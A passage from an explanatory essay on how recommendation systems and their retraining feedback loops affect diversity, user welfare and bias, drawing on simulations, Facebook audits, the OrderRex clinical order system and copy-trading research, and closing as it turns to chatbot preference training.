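Fleder and Hosanagar were mainly interested in a dispute about variety. Customers said recommendations helped them discover new things, while some researchers suspected recommendations made bestsellers even bigger. Both can be true. Suppose four listeners each play only one artist, and no two play the same one. A service introduces them all to a fifth artist, and each listener then splits their plays equally between their old favourite and the new artist. Everyone hears two artists instead of one, but the fifth artist's share of all plays rises from zero to half. The Gini coefficient, the measure of inequality used in the Music Lab experiments, rises from 0.2 to 0.3.

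Fleder and Hosanagar tested whether real algorithms do this by simulating 50 consumers and 50 products as points on a map, where a shorter distance meant a better fit. Each consumer first knew mostly the mainstream products in the middle of the map, plus a few near their own position. Consumers could also choose to buy nothing. A recommendation made the consumer permanently aware of a product and raised the chance of buying it on that occasion.

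They tested two versions of the similar-users method. The plain version recommended whatever was most popular among the consumer's nearest neighbours. The other divided each product's score by its total sales, which penalised bestsellers. Each of 1,000 simulated markets ran for 50 rounds without recommendations and then 50 with them.

| | No recommendations | Plain version | Version that penalises bestsellers |
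|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of sales | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Products known per person | 5.98 | 6.33 | 6.79 |
| Different products bought per person | 1.67 | 1.47 | 1.83 |

Only the version that penalised bestsellers produced the full paradox, in which individuals bought a wider range of products while total sales became more concentrated. Without the penalty, people knew about more products but bought a narrower range.

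Whether recommendations concentrate or spread sales also depends on how consumers chose products before. When consumers had previously relied on a list of the five bestselling products, the Gini coefficient started at 0.85, and both methods lowered it. Recommendations could therefore spread sales more evenly than a bestseller list does while still concentrating them more than browsing does.

### Training once and training repeatedly

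Fleder and Hosanagar compared markets with and without recommendations. Chaney and colleagues studied what retraining adds, using a simulation based on the click model described earlier. Users in this model can judge only part of an item's utility before choosing it, but that part is 98% on average. Recommendations can therefore give them almost no new information about an item and work mainly by changing its position. Real users are different, since much of a recommendation's effect in the MovieLens experiment came from the information it provided.

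Each simulated community had 100 users, some with common tastes and some with rare ones. Ten new items arrived at every step, and each user took exactly one item per step and never the same one twice. Chaney and colleagues compared six systems:

- popularity
- content filtering
- matrix factorization
- social filtering, which uses the choices of people connected to the user
- random order
- an ideal system, which ranks items by the user's true utility

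They trained each system in two ways. In one, users saw only new items in random order for 50 steps, after which the system trained once and made recommendations for another 50. In the other, the start-up period lasted 10 steps and the system then retrained at every one of the remaining 90. They averaged the results over ten simulated communities. (The paper also mentions runs of 1,000 steps, which fits neither schedule.)

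To measure how alike two users' choices were, they used the Jaccard index:

J = items that both users chose / items that at least one of them chose

In the table of viewings at the start, Cleo had watched only the nature series and Ben had watched all three shows. They had one show in common out of three, so their Jaccard index was 1/3. Once Cleo watches the talent show, the index rises to 2/3. It doesn't account for how often each person watched a show or how much they liked it.

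People with similar tastes should make similar choices, so a high index does not by itself indicate a problem. Chaney and colleagues therefore paired each user with the person the system calculated to be most similar, then subtracted the index for the same pair under the ideal system. A result above zero meant that the pair's choices overlapped more than their tastes would explain.

When the systems were trained only once, overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. With repeated training, every system except random order pushed overlap above the ideal level, and the excess kept growing. The same systems also made randomly paired users more alike than the ideal system did. Popularity had the largest effect on these pairs and content filtering the smallest.

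The evidence on utility is weaker than the claim in the paper's title that the feedback loop "decreases utility". The claim in the abstract is only that behaviour becomes more homogeneous "without increasing utility". The closest thing to evidence of individual harm is a plot with one point per user, in which users with lower utility generally had more excess overlap with their nearest neighbour.

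This is a correlation, and both could have the same cause. A model that represents someone's tastes poorly, for instance, will probably give them bad recommendations and also treat them like somebody else. Chaney and colleagues suggest that such minority users may be the ones who lose. The plot also shows utility relative to the ideal system, so someone who falls well short of that ideal can still do better than they would with no recommendations.

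### A different choice of pairs

Even the result on homogenization depends on a small decision about how to pair users. In *Simulation as Experiment*, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) describe spending months rebuilding the simulation from its published description. At first they paired users by their true tastes instead of by the system's numbers, a difference of one line out of hundreds in their program. With this pairing, matrix factorization and content filtering made users less alike than the ideal system did. When they switched to the original pairing, they reproduced the original result.

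Both definitions are reasonable, but they measure different things. Pairing users by the system's numbers selects people the system currently treats as similar, who are likely to be getting similar lists. Pairing them by true tastes selects people who would ideally get similar lists, so a perfect system scores high and an imperfect one can score lower just because it fails to detect the tastes they share. The results for random pairs don't depend on how similar users are defined. They give better support to the claim that the feedback loop makes the whole population more alike than to the claim that it does so within groups of similar users.

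Comparing different simulations is harder still. Winecoff and colleagues examined four that seemed to disagree about whether recommendations narrow people's choices. Some measured whether one person's choices narrowed over time, and others measured whether different people's choices became more alike. Each person's choices can broaden while different people's choices become more alike. *T-RECS* (Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 15 simulations of recommendation systems and related technologies and found that 12 used purpose-built software, which makes it difficult to tell whether a disagreement comes from the theory or the programming.

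### Two simulated years of shopping and listening

More recently, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) used the real purchase histories of 1,021 Amazon customers and listening histories of 366 Last.fm users in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*. They trained eight recommendation models on the early months of each dataset, then simulated two years of further choices, retraining the models every month. Each simulated day, a user made as many choices as the real person had made on that date.

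For each choice, the simulated user either picked from a list of 20 recommendations or chose independently. The researchers set the adoption rate, the share of choices made from the list, at 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% and ran every combination five times. Independent choices came from a pool of 40% generally popular items, 40% items the user had often chosen before and 20% unfamiliar ones, so users leaned toward popular and familiar items even when they ignored the recommendations.

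Barlacchi and colleagues calculated two Gini coefficients. The collective coefficient measures how unevenly all choices are spread over the catalogue. The individual coefficient measures how unevenly one person's choices are spread over the items that person has chosen, and is then averaged over all users.

On the Amazon data, a higher adoption rate generally meant more concentrated sales. The effect was largest for SpectralCF, a model that looks for broad patterns in the network of links between users and items. Its collective Gini coefficient, which measures this concentration, was 0.71 when nobody followed the recommendations and 0.95 when everybody did. When adoption rose from 20% to 80% under this model, coffee purchases rose by 36% and purchases of electrical outlets fell by 86%. Average overlap between users, measured by the Jaccard index, more than doubled between zero and full adoption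 for SpectralCF and two other models.

The coffee example suggests that the 1,448 Amazon "items" are product categories rather than individual products. If so, the results may show little about whether people end up with the same brand of coffee, and even less about whether it is the wrong brand for them.

In the accuracy test before the simulation began, the three models with the strongest effects recommended only about 2%, 4% and 7% of the catalogue, while the other five recommended between 39% and 71%. For SpectralCF, 2% is about 25 items. If everyone chooses from a list of 20 drawn from so few items, sales will be concentrated even without a feedback loop. Barlacchi and colleagues report no runs without retraining, so it isn't clear how much retraining added.

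This narrowness did not buy accuracy either. The most accurate of the eight models on the Amazon data recommended 71% of the catalogue.

On the Last.fm music data, by contrast, which covered more than 9,000 artists, the adoption rate made little difference to the collective Gini coefficient. Overlap between users rose by at most 15%, and it fell slightly under a method based on similar items. The most popular artists gained plays mostly because their existing listeners played them more often, and they attracted almost no new listeners. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute the weaker effect on overlap to the sparser data, since listeners already had fewer artists in common.

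### Did each person's choices become narrower?

At the end of the two years, users with higher adoption rates mostly had more evenly spread choices, especially in music. The team's previous paper, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), had therefore concluded that the feedback loop increases individual diversity while reducing collective diversity, as Fleder and Hosanagar had suggested. The 2026 paper calls the individual gain "illusory" because each person's choices became steadily less evenly spread at every adoption rate. A higher adoption rate made people's choices more diverse at the start but did not stop the decline.

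This reinterpretation calls for caution. If the decline happens at every adoption rate, recommendations are not clearly its cause. Comparing users with different adoption rates in the same month is a better test of their effect, and in that comparison recommendations mostly made individual choices more even.

The other reason is that the individual measure can rise even when a person's behaviour stays the same. Suppose a household buys coffee every month, along with one item it has never bought before. After the first month it has bought two items once each, so its Gini coefficient is 0. After a year it has bought coffee 12 times and 12 other items once each, which gives 0.42. After two years the coefficient is 0.46. The household still tries one new item a month, but its coffee purchases have accumulated. This effect may explain some of the decline in the simulation.

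On the Amazon data, sales became more concentrated and users more alike over the months, and both changes happened faster at higher adoption rates. The changes then slowed, so the market seemed to be approaching a stable level of concentration, not one where a single item takes all the sales. B's share in the two-option example also levels off, at 72.5%.

### How assumptions about users shape the results

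In all these simulations, the researchers had to decide what people know and how they react to a recommendation. The table compares the models discussed so far with two others.

| Simulation | What users know without a recommendation | What a recommendation does |
|---|---|---|
| Fleder and Hosanagar | About 6 of 50 products | Makes the product known and more tempting |
| Chaney and colleagues | About 98% of every item's utility | Moves the item up the list |
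| Hazrati and colleagues | A set number of popular and well-matched items | Makes the item known and doubles its utility when the user chooses |
| Burghardt and Lerman | Nothing, since they see only the recommended item | Offers one item to accept or decline |
| Barlacchi and colleagues | A pool of popular, familiar and new items | Supplies a fixed share of choices |

*Simulating the Impact of Recommender Systems* (Hazrati, Elahi and Ricci, 2020) simulated ten months of choices among Kindle books under five recommendation systems, and varied how many books each user knew about. When users knew about 5,000 books instead of 1,000, choices were less concentrated under all five systems, and the systems' results became more similar. The number of books users knew about affected concentration more than the choice of system did. A simulation whose users know about few items will therefore tend to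 make recommendation systems appear to have a large effect on choices.

How users are assumed to respond to a recommendation also matters. In Hazrati and colleagues' model, an item's utility v is its predicted rating, and the chance of choosing it is proportional to e^v. Doubling v multiplies an item's odds by e^v, which is about 7 for a predicted rating of 2 and about 55 for a rating of 4, so the model assumes that recommendations work much better for items the user would like anyway. In Fleder and Hosanagar's model, a recommendation multiplies the odds by the same factor for every product.

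Hazrati and colleagues found, surprisingly, that recommending the items with the highest average ratings concentrated choices more than recommending the most popular items. The doubling helps to explain this, because highly rated items were more attractive to begin with and so got a larger boost from it. With a weaker or more uniform boost, the gap would probably be smaller.

People's choices had higher average utility under the personalised systems than under the two that gave everyone the same list. The popularity list produced the lowest utility. A version of the similar-users method that penalised popular items produced the highest utility and the most diverse choices of the five systems. In this simulation, then, avoiding bestsellers helped people find things that suited them. But utility was a rating predicted by a factorization model, so the result depends on how well such a model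 captures people's tastes.

Burghardt and Lerman (2022), in *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops*, varied how much choices depend on taste at all. They simulated 4,000 users and 200 items. At each step the system recommended one item to each user, who accepted it with probability

β + (1 − β) × match

where the match is how well the item suits the user, and β is the chance of accepting an item regardless of what it is like. With β at 0, a user is twice as likely to accept an item with a match of 0.5 as one with a match of 0.25. With β at 0.4, the probabilities are 70% and 55%, so an acceptance reveals much less about taste.

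When the system always recommended the item with the highest predicted chance of acceptance, an item could become popular in one run and unpopular in another, as songs did in the Music Lab experiments. Higher values of β made popularity less predictable and less closely related to the items' true appeal. The system learned slowly because it recommended only items it already rated highly, so it got few reactions to items it had underrated. Mixing in some random recommendations made its predictions more accurate and led users to accept more items overall.

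Burghardt and Lerman's result comes closer than most to measuring harm, because a system that had learned less offered people items they were less likely to want. But when β is above zero, some acceptances don't depend on taste, so the number of accepted items is still an imperfect measure of utility.

### Does the minority fall further behind with each round?

De Pasquale and colleagues express the common view that the feedback loop gives disadvantaged groups progressively poorer recommendations. A plausible mechanism is that people who get poor recommendations use the service less, so the system has less data about their group's tastes and the group's recommendations get even worse.

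None of the simulations above tests this directly, because none reports a minority group's utility after each round of retraining. Chaney and colleagues' plot of individual users comes closest. In the two-option example with A locked in, users who prefer B take A in half of their choices however long the loop runs, so their position is permanent but doesn't get steadily worse.

The outcome may differ when people can leave. Shashidhar and colleagues, whose data on departing music listeners appeared earlier, also modelled a system that retrains while majority and niche users decide whether to stay. They derive conditions under which popularity bias is bound to emerge and others under which the system can keep every group. Better algorithms may also counter popularity bias. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports a field experiment at Netflix in which the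 disadvantage of less popular titles shrank as the algorithm matured.

### Why less diversity is not in itself a worse decision

Most of these studies measure diversity, but people can choose more similar things because they have found something better. If a town has one good dentist hardly anyone has heard of, a useful recommendation system will make the residents' choices more alike and improve most of them.

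In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation, the plain version of the algorithm increased the concentration of sales by 1.4% even when recommendations only made consumers aware of products, without making those products more tempting. Yet consumers ended up with products closer to their tastes. The average fit got worse only when recommendations became very persuasive, because people passed over a better product for the recommended one. Sales rose in both situations, so a company could not have told them apart by looking only at its revenue.

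Burghardt and Lerman also simulated a system that knew each user's true chance of accepting each item. Early in the simulation, it concentrated its recommendations heavily on a few items because those items suited many users. Users still accepted more items from it than from any other system. Recommending items at random spread choices more evenly, but fewer users wanted what they were offered.

*Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) presents a theoretical model in which people's choices become narrower even without recommendations, because users who dislike risk stay close to what they know. Recommendations give them information about unfamiliar items, so each person explores more widely, and different people's choices become more alike. The model also shows that more diverse choices do not always make people better off. For example, someone who picks films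 without knowing anything about them may watch a wide variety but enjoy very few.

People may also value having things in common. Fleder and Hosanagar point out that people can talk about a film with friends who have also watched it, a benefit their measure of fit leaves out. A recommendation can also save the effort of searching, and some users would accept a slightly worse match in return.

Conversely, choices can become more diverse but worse. Suppose 60% of users prefer A, the adoption rate is 25%, and B takes the lead. B then gets 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.55, or 55% of choices. The split is now 55 to 45, more even than the 60 to 40 that people would have chosen by themselves. This would count as an improvement on a diversity measure, even though 15% of all choices are now made by people who preferred A but took B.

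## When the choices being copied are themselves mistaken

In the example of options A and B, everyone knew which option suited them and would have picked it without a recommendation. Real people don't always choose what suits them. They scroll for longer than they meant to, order tests out of habit and buy shares because everyone is talking about them. A system could predict these choices perfectly, for majority and minority users alike, and still give bad advice.

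### An impulsive self and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to the host of a party. A guest empties a bowl of potato chips, and the host refills it. The host cannot tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loved the chips or was hoping the host would take them away.

Their model describes someone who views items one at a time, such as posts or short videos. The person has a reflective self, whose preferences count as the person's real ones, and an impulsive self. Four numbers determine what happens:

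- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, until it has had enough.
- W is the value of whatever else the person could do in the time one item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, which then moves on to the next item before the reflective self can stop.

Once the reflective self has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it and cost W each. The averages for a visit are

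items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items the person wanted, and the second covers the ones they viewed on impulse. If the expected utility is negative, the person stays away. The table uses v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8.

| Chance that an item hooks the impulsive self (p) | Items wanted | Items viewed on impulse | Total items viewed | Utility |
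|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.85 | – | – | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

If a platform made its content steadily more compulsive, visits would double in length while the user's utility fell to zero, and then the user would suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only the content's compulsiveness (p) changes, the setting with the longest visits always leaves the user with zero utility.

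The platform in this model aims to make its users happy, but it goes wrong because it observes how long they stay and assumes that longer visits are better. That would be true if p were 0. For instance, raising q from 0.8 to 0.89 would also lengthen visits from five items to nine, but utility would rise from 5 to 9. The platform can't use visit length alone to distinguish this change from the one in the table, which cuts utility to 1.

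Compulsive content isn't always bad for people either, since it may also be worth more to them. Suppose each item's value is 2 + p, with the other numbers as before. Utility then rises from 5 to about 6.5 as p goes from 0 to 0.55, so maximising engagement would have helped people up to that point. Utility then falls, but doesn't reach zero until p is about 0.90, where visits average 14.5 items.

Users in the model know their own weaknesses well enough to predict how a typical visit will turn out, so on average they are never worse off than if they had stayed away. They lose out only on the better service they could have had. Someone who underestimates how long they will stay could end up worse off than if they had stayed away. The paper is theoretical, so it doesn't show how often either kind of loss happens.

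A user who understands the problem can try to teach the system by declining some of its suggestions. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) calculates how much restraint this takes. One of its examples is a person who wants calm music while working, on a service that benefits from longer listening. Suppose the listener plays ten tracks after accepting lively music and four after accepting calm music. If the listener always accepts both, the service has no reason to suggest calm music. It will switch only if the listener accepts lively music less than 40% of the time, because at 40% both kinds average four tracks per suggestion. On a service that ranks by everyone's total plays, one person's restraint would make almost no difference.

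### Inferring what people want

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argue that designers should treat behaviour as indirect evidence of what people want. They compare this to sonar, which records how long a sound takes to return and relies on the physics of sound in water to convert that time into a distance. Inferring a preference from a click likewise requires a theory of how preferences lead to clicks. Collecting more clicks will improve predictions of the next click but can't supply that theory.

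One example is an imaginary smart pantry that reorders whatever its owner eats. The owner used to keep a few small bags of Doritos in the house as a compromise with themselves. The pantry detects that the Doritos always run out, so it orders larger bags, then more of them. This counts as success if the pantry's purpose was to predict what its owner eats.

The same problem arises when software copies experts. Programs that read X-rays usually learn from radiologists' past diagnoses. *The Inversion Problem* cites research suggesting that errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the beginning. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues know of no program for automating medical judgements that allows for fatigue.

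The harm from copying mistaken choices depends on whether the errors are random or shared. If tired radiologists make random slips in both directions, a model trained on thousands of their diagnoses will average most of them out, as a majority vote does in the Condorcet jury theorem. But if the radiologists all tend to miss the same faint shadow, the model will learn to miss it too, and training it on more of their diagnoses won't help.

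### What hurried choices teach a system

*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions, especially on services where people make many small choices. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested whether a system that learns from faster choices gives more biased recommendations. They studied favouritism toward one's own group, which tends to be stronger in snap decisions.

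In their first experiment, Agan and colleagues had 981 people each choose four films from a set of 42. Every film came with a stranger's review, under a randomly assigned name that suggested the reviewer's race and gender. Some participants had 5 minutes and a clock counting down in milliseconds, while others had 15 minutes and a slow clock. The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones, and tested both on the same set of people. They repeated the experiment with 753 white men.

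| | Unhurried | Hurried |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: extra chance of choosing an own-group reviewer's film | 1.4 percentage points | 3.1 percentage points |
| First experiment: algorithm's advantage for own-group reviewers | about 1 place | 2.7 places |
| Second experiment: extra chance of choosing an own-group reviewer's film | 0.8 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| Second experiment: algorithm's advantage for own-group reviewers | 1.9 places | 3.3 places |

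The first experiment fits the theory well. The second is harder to interpret, because neither figure for favouritism in people's own choices differs reliably from zero, and the figure for hurried choices is the lower of the two. The algorithm trained on hurried choices was still more biased, but it isn't clear that this came from greater favouritism in the people.

Ranking can turn a small difference in behaviour into a large one. Suppose two films are equally appealing, but people are three percentage points more likely to pick the one with a name from their own group. An algorithm that sorts by predicted choices will put that film first every time. An algorithm that pools everyone's choices can also apply some users' snap judgements to users who don't share them.

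Agan and colleagues also audited Facebook by asking 662 American users to share their screens and rate posts near the top of their News Feed from 1 (can skip) to 7 (definitely want to see). Among posts that users rated equally, those from friends of the user's own race appeared 1.19 places higher. The researchers found no such gap among 436 users in People You May Know, which suggests new friends, and could rule out one larger than about 0.19 places. In a separate survey, people reported thinking more carefully about adding a friend than about reacting to a post, so the theory predicts a larger gap in News Feed, as the audit found.

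An audit of 200 users in India compared Hindus and Muslims and found a gap of 1.11 places in the News Feed. It detected no gap in friend suggestions, but the sample was too small to rule out one of up to 0.84 places.

Users and the ranking also seem to compound each other's bias. Among American users, 44.7% of the ten posts they most wanted to see came from their own group, compared with 50.5% of the first ten posts in their feed and 59.9% of the last ten posts they had reacted to or commented on. The 59.9% figure comes from only 104 users.

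These audits are weaker evidence about hurried choices than the experiments, because the two Facebook systems differ in many other ways. The feed may also favour close friends, who more often belong to the user's own group. The gap remained among posts from non-relatives, but those could still include close friends. Agan and colleagues also concede that nobody can know a person's true preferences for certain.

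One of two proposed ways to correct a ranking is to ask a small sample of users what they want and learn which kinds of content they choose more often than they say they want. If people click on celebrity gossip 30% of the time but say they wanted it 10% of the time, the system would lower the predicted score of all such posts by 20 percentage points.

The other method compares two kinds of behaviour, such as pausing over a post and commenting on it. If people pause over gossip far more than their comments would suggest, the system treats the difference as a sign of impulse. This doesn't require asking people what they want, but it works only if the second behaviour is more considered than the first, and many people write comments in anger.

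### Tastes that grow with exposure

So far, the user's real preferences have stayed fixed while the system misread them. Preferences may also shift toward whatever the system recommends. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, a study carried out partly at Facebook, model this for matrix factorization. The system computes an item's score s as usual, then predicts that the user will like the item with probability

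σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The model assumes that exposure strengthens whatever leaning the user already has. For a positive score, the true probability of liking the item is

σ(s) + γ × (1 − σ(s)) × 2.33 × s × e^(−s²)

where γ, between 0 and 1, is how easily the user's tastes shift. With γ = 0.5 and a score of 0.5, the system predicts a 62% chance, and the true chance is 79%. The user's reactions are better than expected, so the system raises the score. At a score of 1 it predicts 73%, but the true chance is now 85%, and the score goes up again. For negative scores the process runs the other way, and the user likes the item less than the system predicts.

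Kalimeris and colleagues prove that this process has no stable resting point. If the items vary enough to provide information about every number in the user's list, the overall size of those numbers keeps growing. In simulations, the predicted chance that the user would like each item moved toward 0 or 1, and recommendations narrowed to items similar to those the user initially leaned toward.

They also simulated a catalogue of 100,000 items in which 1% were problematic, such as violent videos, and a user with some initial interest in them. The system showed this user more and more of the problematic items, even when they made up only 0.1% of the catalogue. Borderline items contributed to this increase because the user's reactions to them raised the scores of the more extreme ones.

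The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that people like an item more than the system predicts whenever the item's score is positive. Under that assumption, the score has to rise. The model leaves out people who get bored of what they see repeatedly. It also doesn't represent what users think of their own tastes. The simulated user comes to like the problematic videos, so calling the result harmful requires a judgement from outside the model, perhaps that the person would have objected if they had known in advance where their tastes would end up.

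The study's field test, on a Facebook video service, covered users for whom videos with borderline nudity had made up more than 25% of what they saw over a week. The system multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for a treatment group of 37,000, and another 37,000 formed the control group. Over three weeks, the treatment group saw less and less of this content compared with the control group, and its members' likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

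This tests the remedy but doesn't show that the system had amplified anyone's tastes, since some of these users may always have wanted such videos. Still, if the old recommendations had suited them, interactions should have fallen or stayed the same when the system showed fewer of these videos. The increase is therefore some evidence that the system had been showing them too many, though interactions are only a rough measure of utility.

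### Suggestions learned from doctors' past orders

It's often unclear whether a user's choice of video was a mistake. Doctors' choices are easier to judge, because researchers can compare them with clinical guidelines and with what happened to the patients.

A doctor who admits a patient to hospital orders a batch of drugs, tests and scans. Hospitals provide order sets, which are checklists that committees write for common conditions. Instead of using these checklists, OrderRex, a system built by Jonathan Chen and colleagues at Stanford, learns its suggestions from past orders, much as a shop tells customers what other buyers of an item also bought.

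*OrderRex clinical user testing* (Kumar, Aikens and colleagues, 2020) describes a version that learned from the records of more than 74,000 patients between 2009 and 2014. This version shows two lists of ten orders. The first contains the orders most likely to come next, given the patient's record so far. The second works against popularity bias by listing orders that are less common overall but unusually frequent in similar cases. A routine blood count would rank high on the first list, and a test of spinal fluid for suspected meningitis would rank high on the second.

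Developers usually test such systems by checking whether the suggestions match what doctors went on to order. In Chen's early tests, 38% of OrderRex's top ten suggestions matched, compared with 33% for a list of the most common orders. In *ClinicNet*, Wang, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on 57,624 patients' records, and 32% of its suggestions matched, compared with 15% for the hospital's order sets. But if every doctor orders an unnecessary test, this method counts a suggestion to order it as correct. Atlas of Science's *OrderRex: doctors who ordered this also ordered* leaves open whether past practice represents "the wisdom of the crowd or the tyranny of the mob".

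One way to test whether a system is copying mistakes is to have it learn only from the best doctors. For each of 1,822 clinicians, Chen's group compared the number of patients who died within 30 days with the number expected. It classed 397 as low-mortality and 110 as high-mortality. Chen's reason for using deaths, quoted in Stanford Medicine's blog Scope, was that "you can't really game mortality".

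The researchers then trained one model on patients of the low-mortality clinicians and another on patients of all clinicians. They scored each model by the chance that it ranked a random appropriate order above a random other order. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Suggestions from | Agreement with guidelines, range over six diagnoses | Agreement with care of patients who did better than expected |
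|---|---|---|
| All clinicians | 0.86–0.91 | 0.91 |
| Low-mortality clinicians | 0.79–0.84 | 0.87 |
| The hospital's own order sets | 0.65–0.77 | 0.78 |

The crowd did better than both the selected doctors and the committees, probably partly because it supplied more data. The model for all clinicians learned from 5,230 patients, and the low-mortality model from only 1,046. The joke ratings showed the same trade-off between a broad crowd and a few well-chosen people. At this sample size, narrowing the pool did more harm than good, but the comparison doesn't show that the average doctor's habits are better than the best doctors' habits. Both standards also measure agreement with a pattern of care, so they don't show whether following the suggestions would have saved anyone.

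Kumar and colleagues tested how doctors use the suggestions. Each of 43 physicians treated five simulated patients, with OrderRex available for three chosen at random. Four of the study's authors, all doctors, agreed on a score for each order from −10 (very inappropriate) to +10 (very appropriate).

The physicians used the suggestions in 127 of the 129 cases where they could. Their average score per order barely changed, falling by 0.11 points with a margin of error of about 0.3. They placed about 9% more orders, a median of 16 instead of 15, but the study found no clear change in the number of useless or harmful orders. The suggestions therefore neither improved nor clearly harmed the quality of decisions, though one more order per patient means many more orders across a hospital.

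Kumar and colleagues trained the system on data up to 2014 and did not update it afterwards, so their trial did not test the effects of retraining. If a hospital retrained it on orders placed with its help, the extra orders it had prompted would count as new evidence that doctors want them. Kumar and colleagues note the risk that such systems lead doctors to follow common practices that are not necessarily good.

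More recent projects rely on an outside standard instead of doctors' habits. *Evaluating acute image ordering for real-world patient cases via language model alignment* (2025) describes language models that choose scans based on radiology guidelines. The researchers compared the models with standard care, then tested them as assistants to medical students and emergency medicine residents who ordered scans for simulated patients. A system that copied clinicians perfectly would reproduce all their departures from the guidelines, although some departures may have been right for the patient. *Optimizing Order Sets With a Large Language Model–Powered Multiagent System* (2025) uses language models to compare each item in a hospital's order sets with published evidence, and leaves experts to approve the changes. The system is particularly useful for finding missing items, which human reviewers struggle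 to spot and which past orders can't reveal if nobody ordered them.

Another approach is to learn directly from outcomes. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (2025) studies drugs that remove excess fluid from breathless patients. It first builds a model that imitates clinicians. The estimated death rate under that model's choices is 6.2%, which matches the real rate. The paper then uses this model as a baseline for a second one that aims to reduce deaths. The results are simulated from one hospital's old records, and no patient in those records received the treatments that only the second model would have chosen.

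### Copying other investors

Investing also has a measurable outcome, but unlike with films and blood tests, a choice's popularity makes it a worse deal. When many people buy the same share at once, its price rises. If a share is worth $10 and a rush of buyers pushes it to $11, anyone who buys at $11 loses about 9% when the price returns to $10.

The American brokerage Robinhood displayed a list of the 100 shares most widely held by its customers, and another of the shares whose prices had moved most that day, up or down. Barber, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns*, found that Robinhood's customers crowded into fewer shares than other small investors did. The shares they bought most heavily each day returned an average of 4.7% less than expected over the next 20 trading days, or $47 less on a purchase of $1,000.

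The study attributes the crowding partly to inexperienced customers and partly to the app's design. The returns alone don't show how much each contributed, because these customers might have crowded into the same shares without any list. Whoever sold to them at the inflated price gained, so investors as a whole lost much less than these customers did.

Copy trading platforms such as eToro show how well their traders have done and let customers duplicate those traders' trades automatically. *Copy Trading* (Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2020) tested how this affects risk-taking in a laboratory market. Participants took significantly more risk when they could see how successful others had been, and more still when they could copy them directly.

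A ranking by past success favours gamblers. Suppose 500 people hold a safe investment that earns 3%, and 500 make a bet that gains or loses 40% with equal probability. After one round, people who bet and won hold the top 250 or so places. The bet has an average return of zero, so a newcomer who copies the leader gives up the safe 3% and takes on a large risk. Popularity plays no part in this error, which occurs because a ranking based on real results still doesn't separate luck from judgement.

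OrderRex learns by estimating from past records which orders go with which patients. Robinhood's lists only count and sort, and copy trading displays results and repeats one chosen person's trades, so none of the harm measured in investing comes from a personalised model. A list that only counts can still create a feedback loop, as the ranking by total viewings did.

### Who decides what counts as a mistake

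One objection is that people's choices are their own business. A service that overrides them because it claims to know what people really want is paternalistic, and it may also be wrong.

The research itself partly supports this reply. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self is the real one, which is a choice to favour its preferences. *The Inversion Problem* concedes that automatic choices are sometimes substantially better than deliberate ones, particularly when someone has had long practice in a predictable setting, as with an experienced nurse's hunch. What people say they want is also distorted, because a person who asks for more documentaries may be describing someone they would like to be.

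Outside observers can also be wrong about which choices are mistakes. In the experiment with muscle injuries, the researchers counted a physiotherapist as the inferior choice, but many patients could reasonably disagree. Facebook's test reduced borderline videos for everyone above a threshold, including any users who were content with them. An investor who buys a fashionable share and loses money may have enjoyed the gamble. This objection is weaker for dominated options, or when a doctor misses a dangerous infection, because the person choosing would usually agree that the choice was a mistake.

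But a service that ranks options has to put something first, and ranking by clicks isn't neutral, because it usually favours what people choose on impulse. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) describe a dilemma in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*. Leaving people alone respects their differences but does nothing about their mistakes, while nudging them to address those mistakes requires assumptions about what is good for everybody. Ludwig and colleagues propose that AI could help each person work out what they would choose after thinking it through. This would avoid imposing an answer, provided that the AI doesn't steer the person toward one. But chatbots that learn from users' approval also have difficulty distinguishing what people like from what is good for them.

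Correcting mistakes can also lead a service to favour the majority again, at the minority's expense. Suppose ten people watch late-night comedy clips. Eight wish they had gone to bed, and each loses 1 unit of utility by watching. The other two work night shifts and gain 5 units each. In a survey, 80% of viewers would say they regret watching. If the service responded by hiding the clips from everyone, the eight would be better off by a total of 8 units, but the two would lose a total of 10.

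The remedy is to learn which choices each person regrets, but a service has far fewer statements of regret than clicks from each person. It would have to fill the gaps with other people's answers, so a night worker with a short record would again get whatever suits most users.

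## Chatbots and AI agents trained on many people's preferences

Chatbot training pools many people's judgements into one model that everybody uses, rather than only filling the gaps in one person's record. The model receives no information about who made each judgement.

Companies build a chatbot in stages, starting with a base model, a neural network trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company then trains the base model on ideal responses written by people or by existing models. Next, the company has the model answer many prompts, scores each answer, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

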